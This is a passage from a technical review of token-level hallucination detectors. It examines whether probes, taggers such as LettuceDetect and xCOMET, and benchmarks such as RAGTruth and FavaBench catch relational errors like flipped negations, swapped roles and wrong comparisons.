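Obeso and colleagues also tried using a probe to make the model abstain. Llama-3.3-70B answered short factual questions, and the system replaced the answer with "I don't know" whenever any token scored above 0.5. Accuracy on the questions it still answered rose from 28% to 50%, but the share of questions it answered fell from 76% to 19%. Overall, it answered about 10% of all the questions correctly, compared with 21% before. The researchers don't consider the probes reliable enough for production use.

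### How relational errors enter the labels

Obeso and colleagues told Claude, which labeled the training data, that an entity must not only exist but also be "correct in the context of the sentence and the instruction". If an answer wrongly says that Lise Meitner died in Vienna, Claude should mark "Vienna" as unsupported, even though Vienna is real. A false relation can therefore enter the training data as an error label on a real entity.

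Such labels must be common, because dates, people and organizations were the three most common types of entity in the test data. "1948" is a real year, and it is wrong only if the event happened at another time. Even if we count a lone wrong date as an entity error, a probe can't detect it by checking whether the year exists. A good part of the probes' training therefore involved judging whether a real item fits its sentence.

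The instructions don't cover other relational errors well. Claude had to verify people, organizations, places, dates and events, quantities, and citations, and to extract "just the entity itself, not surrounding context". That list covers a false count, which is a wrong quantity, but not a wrong "after" or "shorter", or a missing "never".

Claude sometimes marked more than an entity. On Llama-3.1-8B's answers, the median span was 5 tokens long, but a tenth of the spans had about 13 tokens or more. Obeso and colleagues found that many of the long spans came from relational errors, such as "elected to the National Academy of Sciences in 1946". The Academy is real, but the scientist may never have been a member, or may have been elected in a different year, such as 1950. Claude would label the whole phrase in either case, so the labels alone don't show which kind of error a span contains.

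Of the 50 randomly chosen spans that Obeso and colleagues print, four contain a verb, six give a count, and none compares two things or puts two events in order. The list doesn't show which spans are false, but it suggests that the probes had more chances to learn about wrong counts than about wrong verbs or comparisons.

### Evidence against a blind spot

Obeso and colleagues split the results for Llama-3.1-8B by type of entity and found broadly similar AUCs for all types with at least 200 examples. This counts against the idea that the probes mainly detect made-up names, because they would then do much worse on dates. However, the split doesn't separate kinds of error. A wrong person's name falls in the same category whether nobody by that name exists or a real person is in the wrong role.

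MATH provides stronger evidence because it has no entities to flag. In a step such as "7 × 8 = 54", no number is fabricated, and the error is in how the step relates them. The LoRA probes had an AUC of 0.88 on both Llama models, although their training labels came from factual answers. Obeso and colleagues scored each solution by its highest-scoring token, so any word or symbol could cause a solution to be flagged.

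It is less clear what the probes detect in these solutions, because the label depends only on whether the final answer is right. A probe could do well by detecting that a problem is hard for the model, without detecting the false step. Semantic entropy is a useful comparison because it measures only uncertainty, by sampling several answers, grouping them by meaning and measuring how much they disagree. On Llama-3.1-8B's long factual answers, the linear probe beat semantic entropy by 0.13 in AUC. On MATH it was slightly behind, at 0.845 against 0.852. With the 70B model, the probe was ahead by 0.07.

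Solution length may also explain the result, since hard problems need longer solutions and a longer text has more chances of a high maximum score. But token entropy and perplexity (a measure of how improbable each token was) also used the maximum and reached only 0.69 to 0.78, so length is unlikely to explain the whole result.

The probes also worked on text by other models, usually with an AUC only 0.02 to 0.04 lower. A probe on the model reading the text has no access to the writing model's internal signs of uncertainty, so it must be using how the text fits with what the reading model has learned. That is encouraging for relational errors, because if the reading model has learned that Ana hired Ben, its activations could reflect the error in "Ben hired Ana" even if the writing model generated it with high confidence.

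Obeso and colleagues did not measure recall on relational errors as a class. It can't be inferred from the overall figures either, because if 10% of the labelled errors were relational, a probe could miss all of them and still have an overall recall of 72%. Claude wrote a short note explaining each verdict, so someone could use the notes to separate invented items from real items in false claims. That count would still leave out any relational errors that Claude never marked.

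### Putting the error on the last argument

Another dataset, HalluEntity, has a written rule for which words to mark as an error. In *Can Your Uncertainty Scores Detect Hallucinated Entity?*, Yeh, Kamachee and colleagues (2025) split 157 ChatGPT biographies into 18,785 words and phrases. They call all of these entities, including ordinary words such as "is" and "born". About 15% are false. To label them, GPT-4o mapped atomic claims already labeled true or false back onto the text, and people then checked the results.

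One biography has the sentence "He was born on March 9, 1941, in Ramos Mejia". The claim about the date is true and the claim about the place is false, so "Ramos Mejia" gets the error label. Words that the two claims share, such as "was born", count as true. Ramos Mejía is a real town in Argentina, so the error is in the connection between a real person and a real place, but the rule labels only the place name.

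This convention makes sense for a monitor that reads from left to right, because the sentence doesn't become false until the town appears. Yeh and colleagues found that 9% of the first six words of a sentence were hallucinated, compared with 36% of the last six, and the convention probably contributes to that difference. It works less well when the wrong word is the verb. If the man died in Ramos Mejía, "born" is the word to correct, but the rule would still mark the town. A monitor could then get full credit for flagging the town even if it gave "born" a score of zero.

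Yeh and colleagues tested uncertainty scores on these labels, and most did badly. Negative log-likelihood, entropy and claim-conditioned probability each had an AUC of 0.57 when computed with probabilities from Llama-3-8B. The best score, Focus, reached 0.78. It gives non-keywords a score of zero and raises a keyword's score when the model attended to earlier words with high uncertainty.

Focus works well on average because names, nouns and numbers are wrong more often than other words. But Yeh and colleagues found that it missed a larger share of the errors on verbs, auxiliaries and adverbs, which often express who did what or whether it happened. This weakness comes from the design of the score, and the overall AUC doesn't show it.

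### The first token of an error

The span-max rule needs only one token in each false span to stand out. Obeso and colleagues chose it partly because Orgad and colleagues had found that the signal concentrates on a few tokens. Snel and Oh (2025), in *First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones*, examined which tokens carry the signal when it is next-token uncertainty. They recomputed four models' token probabilities for the hallucinated spans in RAGTruth and measured the AUC separately for the first token of a span, the second, and so on.

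Entropy and perplexity each had an AUC close to 0.8 on the first token of a span. On later tokens, which make up most of the median span of six to eight tokens, the AUC was only slightly above 0.5. This makes sense for an invented name, because several surnames may be plausible at first, but the rest is predictable after the first syllable. The first-token result varied a great deal between responses.

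Hidden states seem to hold the signal for longer. Gupta and Buscaldi (2026), in *External Observers May See More Clearly*, trained a small neural network to classify each token from its hidden states alone. On answers by SmolLM2, a model with 1.7 billion parameters, the network had an AUC of 0.90 for the first token of a hallucinated span and 0.72 for later tokens in the span. However, these first tokens make up only about 2% of the text. When the network had to label each token, it found 39% of them, and only 32% of the tokens it labelled as first tokens were correct.

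The first token of a relational error may not reveal the error. In "elected to the National Academy of Sciences in 1946", the word "elected" is unremarkable in a scientist's biography, and the claim becomes specific enough to be false only at "National" or later. Snel and Oh pooled all the error types in RAGTruth, so their result doesn't show whether false relations follow the same pattern as invented details.

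### Do wider labels close the gap?

A developer could keep scoring tokens but train on labels that cover more kinds of error. TokenHD, a detector that Min and colleagues released in May 2026, does this for mathematical reasoning. Four language models marked the errors in GPT-4o-mini's solutions and were instructed to extract complete pieces of text, not just symbols. The criteria for human raters count false inferences as errors. These include reversed implications, where a solution infers "if B then A" from "if A then B", which swaps the roles of A and B without fabricating anything.

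The largest detector, with 8 billion parameters, had a token-level F1 score of 65% on 500 competition-style problems. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is high only when both are. Within incorrect solutions, the detector's AUC was 0.87 to 0.90 on four benchmarks for separating wrong tokens from correct ones. So a token-level monitor can locate many errors that involve no fabricated entity, at least in mathematics. Min and colleagues don't break the results down by type of error, and wrong calculations may be much easier to catch than reversed implications.

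Their tests on computer code show how much the training examples matter. The detector trained only on mathematics had F1 scores of 49% and 41% on two sets of programming problems. The same kind of detector, still scoring one token at a time, reached 74% and 70% when code was added to its training data.

One step in preparing the training data can filter out relational errors, though. Min and colleagues average the marks from the four models, giving more weight to the more accurate ones, and discard any solution in which no token's average reaches 0.5. A solution can therefore be discarded when the models mark different words in the same wrong step, which is most likely when the error can't be traced to a single word.

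RAGTruth's labels are also wide, but recall on contradictions is still low. *Hallucination Span Detection with Input-Side Evidence Alignment* (2026) reports recall of 76% on obvious and 83% on subtle additions that the source doesn't support, but only 16% on obvious and 18% on subtle contradictions of the source. A contradiction often reuses the source's words in the wrong combination. Rarity doesn't easily explain the gap, because obvious contradictions made up more of the marked text than subtle additions did.

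Wider spans also produce more false alarms under the span-max rule. Suppose each correct token has a 2% chance of scoring above the threshold, independently of the others. A correct span of 5 tokens then triggers a false alarm 10% of the time, and a span of 13 tokens 23% of the time. Real token scores aren't independent, so the difference would probably be smaller, but a developer who labels whole clauses may still need a higher threshold, which would reduce recall.

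In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) used the prompts from Obeso and colleagues but widened the labels by defining an entity as a single checkable claim. One probe finds where each claim begins and ends by predicting whether a token belongs to the same claim as the token before it. A second probe reads the hidden states across the whole claim and gives the claim one probability of being false, instead of scoring each token separately. Prasad and colleagues found this two-step design critical for a high true-positive rate. They did not report results for relational errors separately.

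Knowing the exact location of an error may do little to help a model correct it. Min and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini retry problems it had got wrong, and it corrected 16.9% of them when told only that its answer was incorrect. It corrected 19.1% when the suspect paragraphs were marked, 19.9% when the suspect tokens were marked, and 20.3% when the true error spans were marked.

None of these studies compares recall on the same relational errors when the same probe is trained on entity labels and on clause labels. TokenHD's results on code suggest that clause labels would help. The low recall on contradictions in RAGTruth suggests that some of the gap would remain, and that a monitor may also need to combine information from several tokens before it gives a score.

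## Detectors tested on single planted errors

Recall on RAGTruth's contradictions is low, but those contradictions differ from its invented passages in topic, length and wording as well as in type of error, so it's hard to tell which difference causes the low recall. In a planted-error test, researchers change one thing in a correct text to make it false and run the detector on both versions, so any rise in the score is due to the edit. If the score doesn't change, the detector is insensitive to that error in that text.

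Some tests count how often the detector gives the false version a higher error score than the true one. Others count flags at a fixed threshold, as a deployed monitor does. If the true version scores 0.10 and the false one 0.12, the detector ranks the pair correctly, but at a threshold of 0.5 it flags neither. Edits can also change a score for reasons unrelated to truth, so careful tests include harmless edits, such as deleting commas, to measure this effect.

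A planted-error test doesn't measure how often models make the error unprompted, and a script that plants errors may produce false sentences that no model would write. Such a test also can't cover text that misleads by how it arranges true statements, because that text contains no false claim to plant.

### Early tests in machine translation

Word-level quality estimation was an early kind of token-level monitor. It labels each word of a translation as good or bad without a correct translation to compare it with. The early planted-error tests mostly used sentence-level quality estimation, which gives the whole sentence one quality score.

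*Pushing the Right Buttons* (Kanojia, Fomicheva et al., 2021) tested five such systems on 3,550 English translations that people had rated highly. The harmless edits changed punctuation, capital letters or words like "the". The harmful edits changed the meaning, for instance by deleting "not" or replacing words with their antonyms. The best system's average score fell more after harmful edits than after harmless ones. For translations from Russian, it was 0.81 before editing, 0.78 after harmless edits and 0.66 after harmful ones.

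But deleting a negation or substituting antonyms lowered the detector's scores only about as much as the harmless edits did. (Nepali was an exception, but only four of the Nepali sentences contained a negation.) One translation said that a man "had not intended to offend Buddhism". Deleting "not" lowered its score from 0.83 to 0.82. Other harmful edits lowered scores much more, so the average hid this failure. Moghe, Fazla and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Translation Meta Evaluation through Translation Accuracy Challenge Sets*, criticize the field's habit of averaging over large test sets.

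Amrhein, Moghe and Guillou (2022), in *ACES*, built a much larger test, with 36,476 examples in 146 language pairs. Each example has a source sentence, a reference translation known to be correct, a good translation and an incorrect one. In one of them, a man spoke in Oslo in 1932 and in Zurich in 1936, and the incorrect translation exchanges the cities. For each metric (a program that scores translations), Amrhein and colleagues computed

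τ = (pairs ranked correctly − pairs ranked wrongly or tied) / all pairs

The share of pairs ranked correctly is therefore (1 + τ)/2. On sentences with rearranged words, like the one about Oslo and Zurich, metrics that used the reference had an average τ of 0.05, and metrics that used only the source had 0.23. This means they ranked about 53% and 62% of pairs correctly. Random guessing would get 50%.

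These examples are harder than minimal pairs. The incorrect translation repeats most of the reference's wording, while the good one paraphrases it ("guest speaker" for "invited spokesman"). A metric that rewards shared words will often score the false version higher. Amrhein and colleagues found the same effect with wrong names and numbers, such as "Garza" in place of "Madonna". The metrics did worse the more the good translation's wording differed from the reference's, and those that used the reference declined faster. A monitor with a fixed threshold has a somewhat similar task, because it must give a falsehood in familiar words a worse score than a truth in unfamiliar ones.

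### A tagger that catches planted negations

*Identifying Weaknesses in Machine Translation Metrics Through Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (2022) found that COMET, a widely used translation metric, was insensitive to errors in numbers and names. In *BLEU Meets COMET* (2023), Glushkova, Zerva and Martins added sentence-level features and word-level error tags during training, and the resulting metrics penalized such errors more.

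xCOMET, a successor to COMET, is a token-level monitor as well as a metric. It labels every token of a translation as correct or as a minor, major or critical error. To test it, Guerreiro, Rei and colleagues (2023), in *xCOMET*, planted single errors in English translations that it had passed as error-free. The table shows how many of the edited translations still got no flag at all. Each range covers two sizes of the model.

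| Planted error | From Chinese | From Hebrew |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | 0.2% | 3.9–4.9% |
| Changed number | 2.9–3.2% | 0–0.2% |
| Changed name | 3.7–6.9% | 7.0–9.8% |
| Added text | 3.7–10.7% | 6.2–7.4% |

xCOMET missed fewer negation errors than wrong names, which is evidence against the idea that scoring tokens one at a time makes a monitor insensitive to negation. Guerreiro and colleagues suggest that xCOMET's improvement over earlier metrics came from training data with many bad translations, including one dataset of deliberately planted errors.

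xCOMET's training on errors made in a similar way also makes the test easier than it looks. Guerreiro and colleagues did not include harmless edits, so xCOMET may have flagged some errors only because a polished sentence had been changed. xCOMET can also compare a translation with a reference as well as with the source, which helps a great deal when the error is a single word, but a monitor of chatbot answers has no reference answer to use.

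Detectors find a much smaller share of real translation errors. Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation*, had professional linguists mark errors in 225 machine-translated test questions in nine languages. The larger xCOMET model found 32% of the marked spans and GPT-5.2 found 44%. This test was stricter, because a prediction counted only if its overlap with a marked span covered at least 80% of the shorter of the two, while in the planted test a flag on any word was enough. Still, a miss rate below 5% on planted negations doesn't mean that a tagger will find 95% of the errors in ordinary output.

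### How LettuceDetect tags an answer

LettuceDetect, a tagger that Kovács and Recski trained on RAGTruth, is the nearest equivalent of xCOMET for answers based on retrieved documents. Its text encoder, ModernBERT, computes a vector for every token in an input of up to 4,096 tokens, and a final layer turns the answer tokens' vectors into probabilities. Only the answer tokens have labels in training, so the model must learn to compare the answer with the documents solely from which answer tokens people marked.

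Two details of how Kovács and Recski trained their detector could make short contradictions hard for it to catch. They started from ModernBERT, which, unlike the encoders in some earlier detectors, had not been trained on pairs of sentences labelled as implying or contradicting each other. They also kept the version of the model with the highest token-level F1. An invented passage of 30 tokens counts 30 times as much toward recall in that score as a single wrong "not", so a model can score well while missing nearly all one-word errors.

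### Flipping one negation, changing one number

Khuyen Tran tested this directly in a small, reproducible experiment described in CodeCut's *Stop Treating Your RAG Grounding Score as a Safety Net*. Tran used the base-size English model, scored each answer by its highest-scoring token, and flagged answers that scored above 0.5. The first run used 200 RAGTruth answers to questions, half of which contained hallucinations. Tran then used scripts to plant one error in each of 100 clean answers, either by flipping a negation or by changing a number to one that does not appear in the source.

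| Answers | Flagged before the edit | Flagged after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| 100 with real hallucinations | – | 75 |
| 100 with one number changed | 16 | 48 |
| 100 with one negation flipped | 13 | 17 |

In one answer, "you can follow these steps" became "you cannot follow these steps", and the score stayed at 0.000. When "15 minutes" for boiling potatoes became "25 minutes", the score rose only to 0.010.

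Flags on unedited answers are false alarms, so the increase after an edit matters more than the total. If no edit removed an existing flag, flipping a negation added a flag to 4 of the 87 answers that had none (about 5%), and changing a number added one to 32 of 84 (38%). With so few answers, the true rate for negation could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 11%, still far below the rate for numbers.

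Tran attributes the pattern to the size of the error. The median hallucinated answer had 134 characters of unsupported text, while the edits changed about two to four characters. Size very likely matters, because a longer span has more tokens that could raise the maximum score. This makes long errors easier to catch but also produces more false alarms on long correct spans.

But edit length can't explain why the detector caught changed numbers much more often than flipped negations, since the negation edits were slightly longer. A more likely reason is that the detector flags whatever is missing from the source, which is enough to catch a new number. "Cannot" is an ordinary word, and to recognize it as an error the detector has to find the matching statement in the source and compare their polarity. Tran's number test may therefore test the detection of fabricated items more than of relations.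 A harder version would use a number that appears in the source for something else, such as the resting time in place of the cooking time.

The results also don't separate the type of error from its length, because every long error was a real hallucination and every short one was a scripted edit. Testing one-word invented names and long passages that contradict the source in its own words would help separate the two. Some scripted negations are also strange. An answer that says "you cannot follow these steps" and then lists the steps is more confusing than misleading, and people marking errors might disagree on what to mark. Negating a specific fact, such as whether customers can export their data, might produce a different result.

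Tran's test also covers only one small model. *A multilingual hallucination benchmark* (2026) describes LettuceDetect models for seven languages, built on other encoders, and adds Danish and Icelandic. The new models are trained on hallucinated answers that a language model wrote for that purpose, so a developer could include as many flipped negations as needed.

xCOMET and LettuceDetect are alike in the respect that the worry about token-level monitors concerns. Both give each token a score, and both read the source and the output together in both directions. Yet xCOMET flagged at least 95% of planted negations, and LettuceDetect's base model flagged hardly any that it wasn't already flagging. The format of the output can't be responsible for that difference. xCOMET is far larger and trained partly on planted errors, and a translation follows its source closely, while an answer may draw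 on one sentence in several pages. Nobody has varied these factors one at a time, so it isn't clear how much each contributes.

### Naming an error instead of finding it

*Halluverse-M3*, the source of the entity, relation and sentence error types defined earlier, is the largest planted-error test organized by these types. Abdaljalil and colleagues started with correct answers to questions and correct summaries of dialogues. A language model then planted one error of a randomly chosen type in each text. A relation edit might change the order of events, a cause or who said something. Two native speakers of each language checked the results and discarded edits that were ungrammatical or introduced no error. This removed many relation edits in Turkish and Hindi, where changing a relation often made the sentence ungrammatical.

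The detectors were 14 language models. Each received both the original and edited texts and had to name the type of error. The table gives Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy. GPT-4o scored slightly higher, but it had also planted the errors, which may have helped it recognize them.

| Language and task | Entity | Relation | New sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, answers | 94% | 84% | 70% |
| English, summaries | 87% | 75% | 63% |
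| Arabic, answers | 91% | 80% | 67% |
| Arabic, summaries | 83% | 72% | 60% |
| Turkish, answers | 90% | 79% | 66% |
| Turkish, summaries | 82% | 71% | 57% |
| Hindi, answers | 86% | 75% | 63% |
| Hindi, summaries | 78% | 66% | 55% |

Every model did best on entity errors and worst on entirely new sentences, in all four languages and on both tasks. Claude scored about 11 percentage points lower on relation errors than on entity errors, and roughly another 12 points lower on new sentences.

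These numbers measure how well the models classified errors, not how often they would detect them. The models were given the correct text and told that the other version contained an error, so they never had to decide whether to flag one. A model that spots an invented sentence but calls it a relation error gets no credit, which probably explains why new sentences were the hardest to classify. An extra sentence is easy to notice beside the original, but it may mention a familiar person in a new role and so look like a changed relation. For a monitor, the order of difficulty could well be reversed, as in Tran's test, where LettuceDetect caught invented passages far more often than small edits.

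The relation category is also mixed, since it includes wrong dates and quantities but leaves out swapped names. The drop from entity to relation errors is consistent enough to suggest that changed relations are harder to recognize, at least for these models, which are now well behind the best available. The drop can't show that any detector is unable to tell relation errors from correct text, because the test has no correct texts on which to measure false alarms.

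### Which planted errors are blind spots?

LettuceDetect's base model barely detects flipped negations, flagging 17% of the edited answers and 13% of the correct ones. The best system that Kanojia and colleagues tested was nearly as weak, as its scores changed about as much for a missing "not" as for missing punctuation. xCOMET clearly can detect flipped negations. Negation seems to be a common weakness that developers can train away, at least for errors that resemble the training examples.

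Changed numbers are harder to detect, but not impossible. LettuceDetect flagged three times as many answers after a number was changed as before, although it missed about half the errors. This result covers wrong values in general and is little evidence about counts such as "three of the five cities", where the monitor has to add up facts stated in different places.

Swapped roles have been tested on translation metrics, which scored whole sentences rather than tokens. Metrics that used a reference ranked barely more than half of the rearranged sentences correctly, partly because they gave higher scores to wording closer to the reference. A monitor that behaved the same way would miss many of these errors. A fair test for LettuceDetect would exchange two names that both appear in the source, so that the error adds no new words to the answer. Wrong comparisons and wrong orders of events also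 need their own tests, because *Halluverse-M3* pools them with other changed relations.

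## Detectors tested on errors that models made themselves

LettuceDetect hardly reacted when a script flipped a negation in a correct answer. How much that matters depends on how often models make negation errors themselves. To find out, researchers collect ordinary model outputs, ask people to mark false or unsupported passages, and sort them by type of error. They can also use these passages to measure what share of each type a detector catches.

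### How common is each kind of error?

Early typologies of model errors dealt with summaries. In FRANK, a 2021 benchmark by Pagnoni, Balachandran and Tsvetkov, people compared machine-written news summaries with the original articles and marked wrong entities separately from wrong predicates, the words that link entities together. The summarizers of that time were much weaker than today's models, so FRANK is now useful mostly for its categories.

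Mishra, Asai and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-grained Hallucination Detection and Editing for Language Models*, adapted such categories to answers written without a source document. Twenty students checked answers from ChatGPT and two Llama 2 models against the web, with two students on each answer. The resulting benchmark, FavaBench, has about 1,000 annotated answers. The table shows the share of each kind of error for two of the models.

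| Kind of error | Example | ChatGPT | Llama 2 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity | a wrong birth date for Lionel Messi | 43% | 56% |
| Relation | Messi "acquired" the club PSG (PSG acquired him) | 5% | 3% |
| Contradicted sentence | Messi was never captain of Argentina | 19% | 20% |
| Invented | Messi's famous "airplane kick" | 14% | 10% |
| Subjective | Messi is the best player in the world | 10% | 6% |
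| Unverifiable | Messi sings to his family in his free time | 10% | 6% |

Relation errors are the rarest kind for both models. An appendix gives quite different shares for some other categories (for example, 28% entity errors and 40% unverifiable statements), but relation errors are again the rarest, at 2%.

These shares leave out many errors that are relational in a broader sense. Mishra and colleagues used the relation category for a wrong verb, preposition or adjective that a small edit could fix. They classed the false denial about Messi's captaincy as a contradicted sentence, and would class a real person in the wrong role as an entity error. They also left out errors in numerical and logical reasoning. The students agreed on the exact type of error only 60% of the time, compared with 75% on whether a sentence contained an error.

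*HalluTruthQA-4K* (Bekhouche, Bouchekif and colleagues, 2026) sorts errors in Arabic answers to questions about Islam, history, science and geography. Four subject experts marked 2,419 erroneous spans, and two research assistants reviewed their work. About 59% of the spans contradicted an established fact, a category that covers wrong people, dates, numbers, places, roles and causes. Another 27% misused evidence, for instance by citing the wrong verse, and 11% were fabrications. Logical inconsistencies made up 1.1%. False negations are one of three kinds of error in that category, so the benchmark contains at most about 27 false negations.

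All these answers came from one model, Fanar-1-9B-Instruct. The mix of error types varied a lot by subject. Fabrications made up 29% of the spans in geography, while 93% of the spans in science contradicted a fact.

Invented things account for only about 10% to 17% of the errors in the main counts for both benchmarks, so a monitor that recognized only made-up names would miss most errors. But many of the other errors involve a single wrong person, date or place, which gives a token-level monitor a particular word to flag.

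The error categories don't separate relational errors from other kinds, so it is hard to tell how many there are. In one Arabic answer, Moses builds ships, but the verified answer is Noah. Both figures belong to the tradition and the mistake is in who did what, but Bekhouche and colleagues classify it as a wrong source attribution, probably because the answer also cites the wrong verses.

Relation errors look far more common in *CHI* (Composite Hallucination Index; Katwe, Balabantaray and Vittala, 2026). They made up 43% of the errors in its news summaries, 52% in medicine, 49% in law and 36% in finance. Quantity errors made up 39% in finance and 18% to 20% in the other three fields.

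Katwe and colleagues don't explain how they sorted these errors, but their index is computed by software that extracts names, subject–verb–object triples and quantities from a summary and looks for each in the source and in a reference summary. With this method, a wrong name can count as a wrong relation. In one of their examples, the summary names the wrong company as a partner in a deal. They call this a wrong partnership relation, but the students working on FavaBench would probably have called it an entity error. Some of the summaries also contained number swaps and reversed relations that the researchers had planted. The 52% for medicine is therefore weak evidence about how often models get relations wrong on their own.

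The rate of numerical errors varies widely between models. Li and Liu (2026), in *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails*, had versions of Mistral-7B summarize 240 financial texts and used pattern-matching software to find figures that the input didn't support. The software flagged a currency amount in 5.4% of the original model's summaries, and some of those were false alarms. The rate rose to 82.5% after fine-tuning on financial writing, and to 90.8% after further training on financial questions and arithmetic. Half of the last model's summaries contained the amount "USD 1011 million", whatever the input was about.

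Those are fabricated numbers, which token-level monitors are well suited to catching. Li and Liu also looked for unsupported claims such as "revenue increased", which are closer to comparisons. The software flagged such claims in 17.9% of the original model's summaries and 3.8% of those by the model trained on financial writing. When the researchers checked a sample by hand, they found that the original model had mostly paraphrased its input faithfully. This kind of software can count invented amounts but can't measure how often models get a comparison wrong.

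### Additions and contradictions in RAGTruth

In RAGTruth, people marked errors in 18,000 outputs that six models wrote from documents or structured data. *Evidence Graph Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) reports that 4.4% of GPT-4's answers to questions had at least one marked span, compared with 51.2% of Llama-2-7B's. Most of the errors in the benchmark therefore come from models that are weak by today's standards.

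*RAGTruth* (2024) separates conflicts, which contradict the source, from baseless information, which the source doesn't support. An evident conflict, such as a wrong number or a misspelled name, is easy to verify. A subtle conflict replaces a term with one that differs in implications or severity. Baseless information can also be evident or subtle.

Miyu Yamada and Yuki Arase measured recall on each error type for the detector they introduced in *Hallucination Span Detection with Input-Side Evidence Alignment*. The detector is based on the idea that only faithful words are predictable from the source. It hides one token of the output and has a text encoder read the source and the rest of the output. The encoder computes a vector for the hidden position, and the detector finds the source token with the most similar vector. If the similarity is below 0.68, the detector flags the hidden token.

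During training, the encoder learns from RAGTruth's labels to give faithful phrases a good match and hallucinated phrases a poor one. The training score c adds two similarities, one for the start of the matching source phrase and one for its end, so it can be as high as 2. The loss for each phrase is

max(0, 1.4 − c) if the phrase is faithful, and max(0, c − 0.8) if it is hallucinated.

The table shows recall on the test data, measured as the share of marked characters that the detector flagged.

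| Type | Answers | Summaries | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evident baseless information | 87.6% | 50.1% | 75.8% |
| Subtle baseless information | 91.2% | 37.7% | 82.9% |
| Evident conflict | 14.0% | 16.6% | 15.8% |
| Subtle conflict | none in the data | 18.3% | 18.3% |

Two of their examples help explain the gap. In the first, the source compares two American employment laws and mentions employers with "four to fifteen employees", but the answer applies one of the laws to employers with "twenty or more". The best match for "twenty" was "four", with a score of only 0.471, so the detector flagged the word. In the second, the source reports that a pharmacists' association opposes certain laws, but in the summary the association urges them. The detector matched "urged" to the corresponding word in the source, "oppose", with a score of 0.787, and so missed the error. Yamada and Arase also give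 three correct words as examples, and all three scored lower than "urged".

They suggest that the detector missed "urged" because the words around it closely resemble the words around "oppose" in the source. The design also contributes, because the detector hides the word it is judging and never compares its prediction with that word. "Urged" and "opposed" would therefore get the same score in that sentence, as long as each is a single token. Only the scores of neighbouring words could differ, because the encoder computes them with the verb visible. By the same reasoning, the detector flagged "twenty" because the source had no good match for that position, not because the number was wrong, and it would have flagged "fifteen or more" as well.

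Whether conflicts are a blind spot also depends on how often the detector flags correct text, which we can calculate from figures that Yamada and Arase report. In the test answers, 5.4% of the characters are hallucinated, and the detector catches 82.7% of these with a precision of 40.9%. In 1,000 characters, it therefore flags about 45 hallucinated ones and 65 correct ones, a false-positive rate of about 7%. It flags evident conflicts only twice as often as correct text. In summaries, the same calculation gives a false-positive rate of about 1.5%, and the detector flags evident conflicts about eleven times as often. Conflicts are thus close to a blind spot in answers, while in summaries the detector gives a real but weak signal of them.

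One of the two researchers also checked 700 words by hand. The detector flagged 59 of the 71 baseless words (83%) and 9 of the 41 conflicting words (22%), and it wrongly flagged 74 of the 588 correct words (13%). With only 41 conflicting words, the difference between 22% and 13% could be due to chance.

Measuring recall by characters may understate how useful the detector would be to a reader on conflicts. In the example about employment laws, the annotators marked nearly 200 characters, including the claim that gives one law the other's range of "four to fifteen employees". A monitor that flagged only "twenty" would alert the reader to the sentence but catch just 3% of the marked characters.

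### Conflicts are not the same as relational errors

The low recall on conflicts does not measure how badly the detector does on relations, because conflicts and baseless additions can each involve either items or relations.

| | The item is wrong or new | The relation is wrong or new |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict | Ana hired Ben in May. | Ben hired Ana in March. |
| Baseless | Ana, a chemist, hired Ben in March. | Ana hired Ben in March and later married him. |

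Yamada and Arase's detector should give "May" the same score as "March", so it would probably miss both sentences in the top row, although only one has a wrong relation. It is more likely to catch the sentences in the bottom row, where the source contains nothing similar to "chemist" or "married". The detector's success seems to depend on whether the source has a close counterpart for the claim. Swapped roles and flipped negations nearly always have one, so the result is discouraging for detecting those errors in particular, but it is much weaker evidence about invented relations.

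Other detectors may do better on conflicts. LettuceDetect takes the word it is scoring as input, so it can give "urged" and "opposed" different scores. In Yamada and Arase's comparison, it also had a higher F1, at 64% compared with 55% on answers and 45% compared with 40% on summaries, but they report recall by error type only for their own detector. LettuceDetect's recall fell from 62% on answers to 36% on summaries. Conflicts make up 7.5% of the marked text in answers and 34% in summaries, so the drop could reflect trouble with conflicts. This isn't strong evidence, though, because Yamada and Arase's own detector was also much worse at catching baseless information in summaries, which the larger share of conflicts can't explain.

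The result is also hard to check on other data. Furumai and colleagues know of no other public benchmark of answers from retrieved documents in which people marked errors finely enough to test token scores.

### Entity and relation errors on FAVA's data

Mishra and colleagues report results for entity and relation errors separately, so their data are more directly relevant. Their detector, FAVA, is a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model that retrieves five Wikipedia passages and rewrites an answer with each error marked, labelled and, if possible, corrected. They trained it on about 35,000 passages in which ChatGPT and GPT-4 had inserted errors, with roughly equal numbers of each type. Relation errors therefore made up 20% of the total, far more than their share in real answers.

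*FRED* (Tan, Huang and Wu, 2025) tested later models on FAVA's planted errors and on new ones planted in answers about financial reports. The table compares F1 scores for naming the right type of error.

| Detector | Errors | Entity | Relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAVA | Llama 2 70B's own | 57% | 35% |
| GPT-4 | Llama 2 70B's own | 56% | 60% |
| o3 | planted, general topics | 67% | 40% |
| Phi-4, fine-tuned | planted, general topics | 55% | 63% |
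| o3 | planted, finance | 64% | 47% |
| Phi-4, fine-tuned | planted, finance | 92% | 88% |

FAVA and o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, do clearly worse on relations than on entities. The fine-tuned Phi-4, which is much smaller than the leading models, does about as well on relations as on entities, or better. This fits other evidence that training examples matter more than any inherent difficulty with relations. But Tan and colleagues planted the errors in the financial test the same way they planted the training errors, so Phi-4 may partly have learned what their edits tend to look like.

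The results on natural errors are too noisy to support firm conclusions. GPT-4's relation score is 60% on Llama 2's answers but only 17% on ChatGPT's. Relation errors make up 3% to 5% of the total, so a handful of cases can change these scores a lot.

As in *Halluverse-M3*, these scores measure how well a detector names the type of error, so a low score doesn't necessarily mean that it missed the errors. FAVA gave the right label in only 33% of the sentences with relation errors in ChatGPT's answers, but it flagged 90% of the sentences with any kind of error.

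### When the labels are wrong

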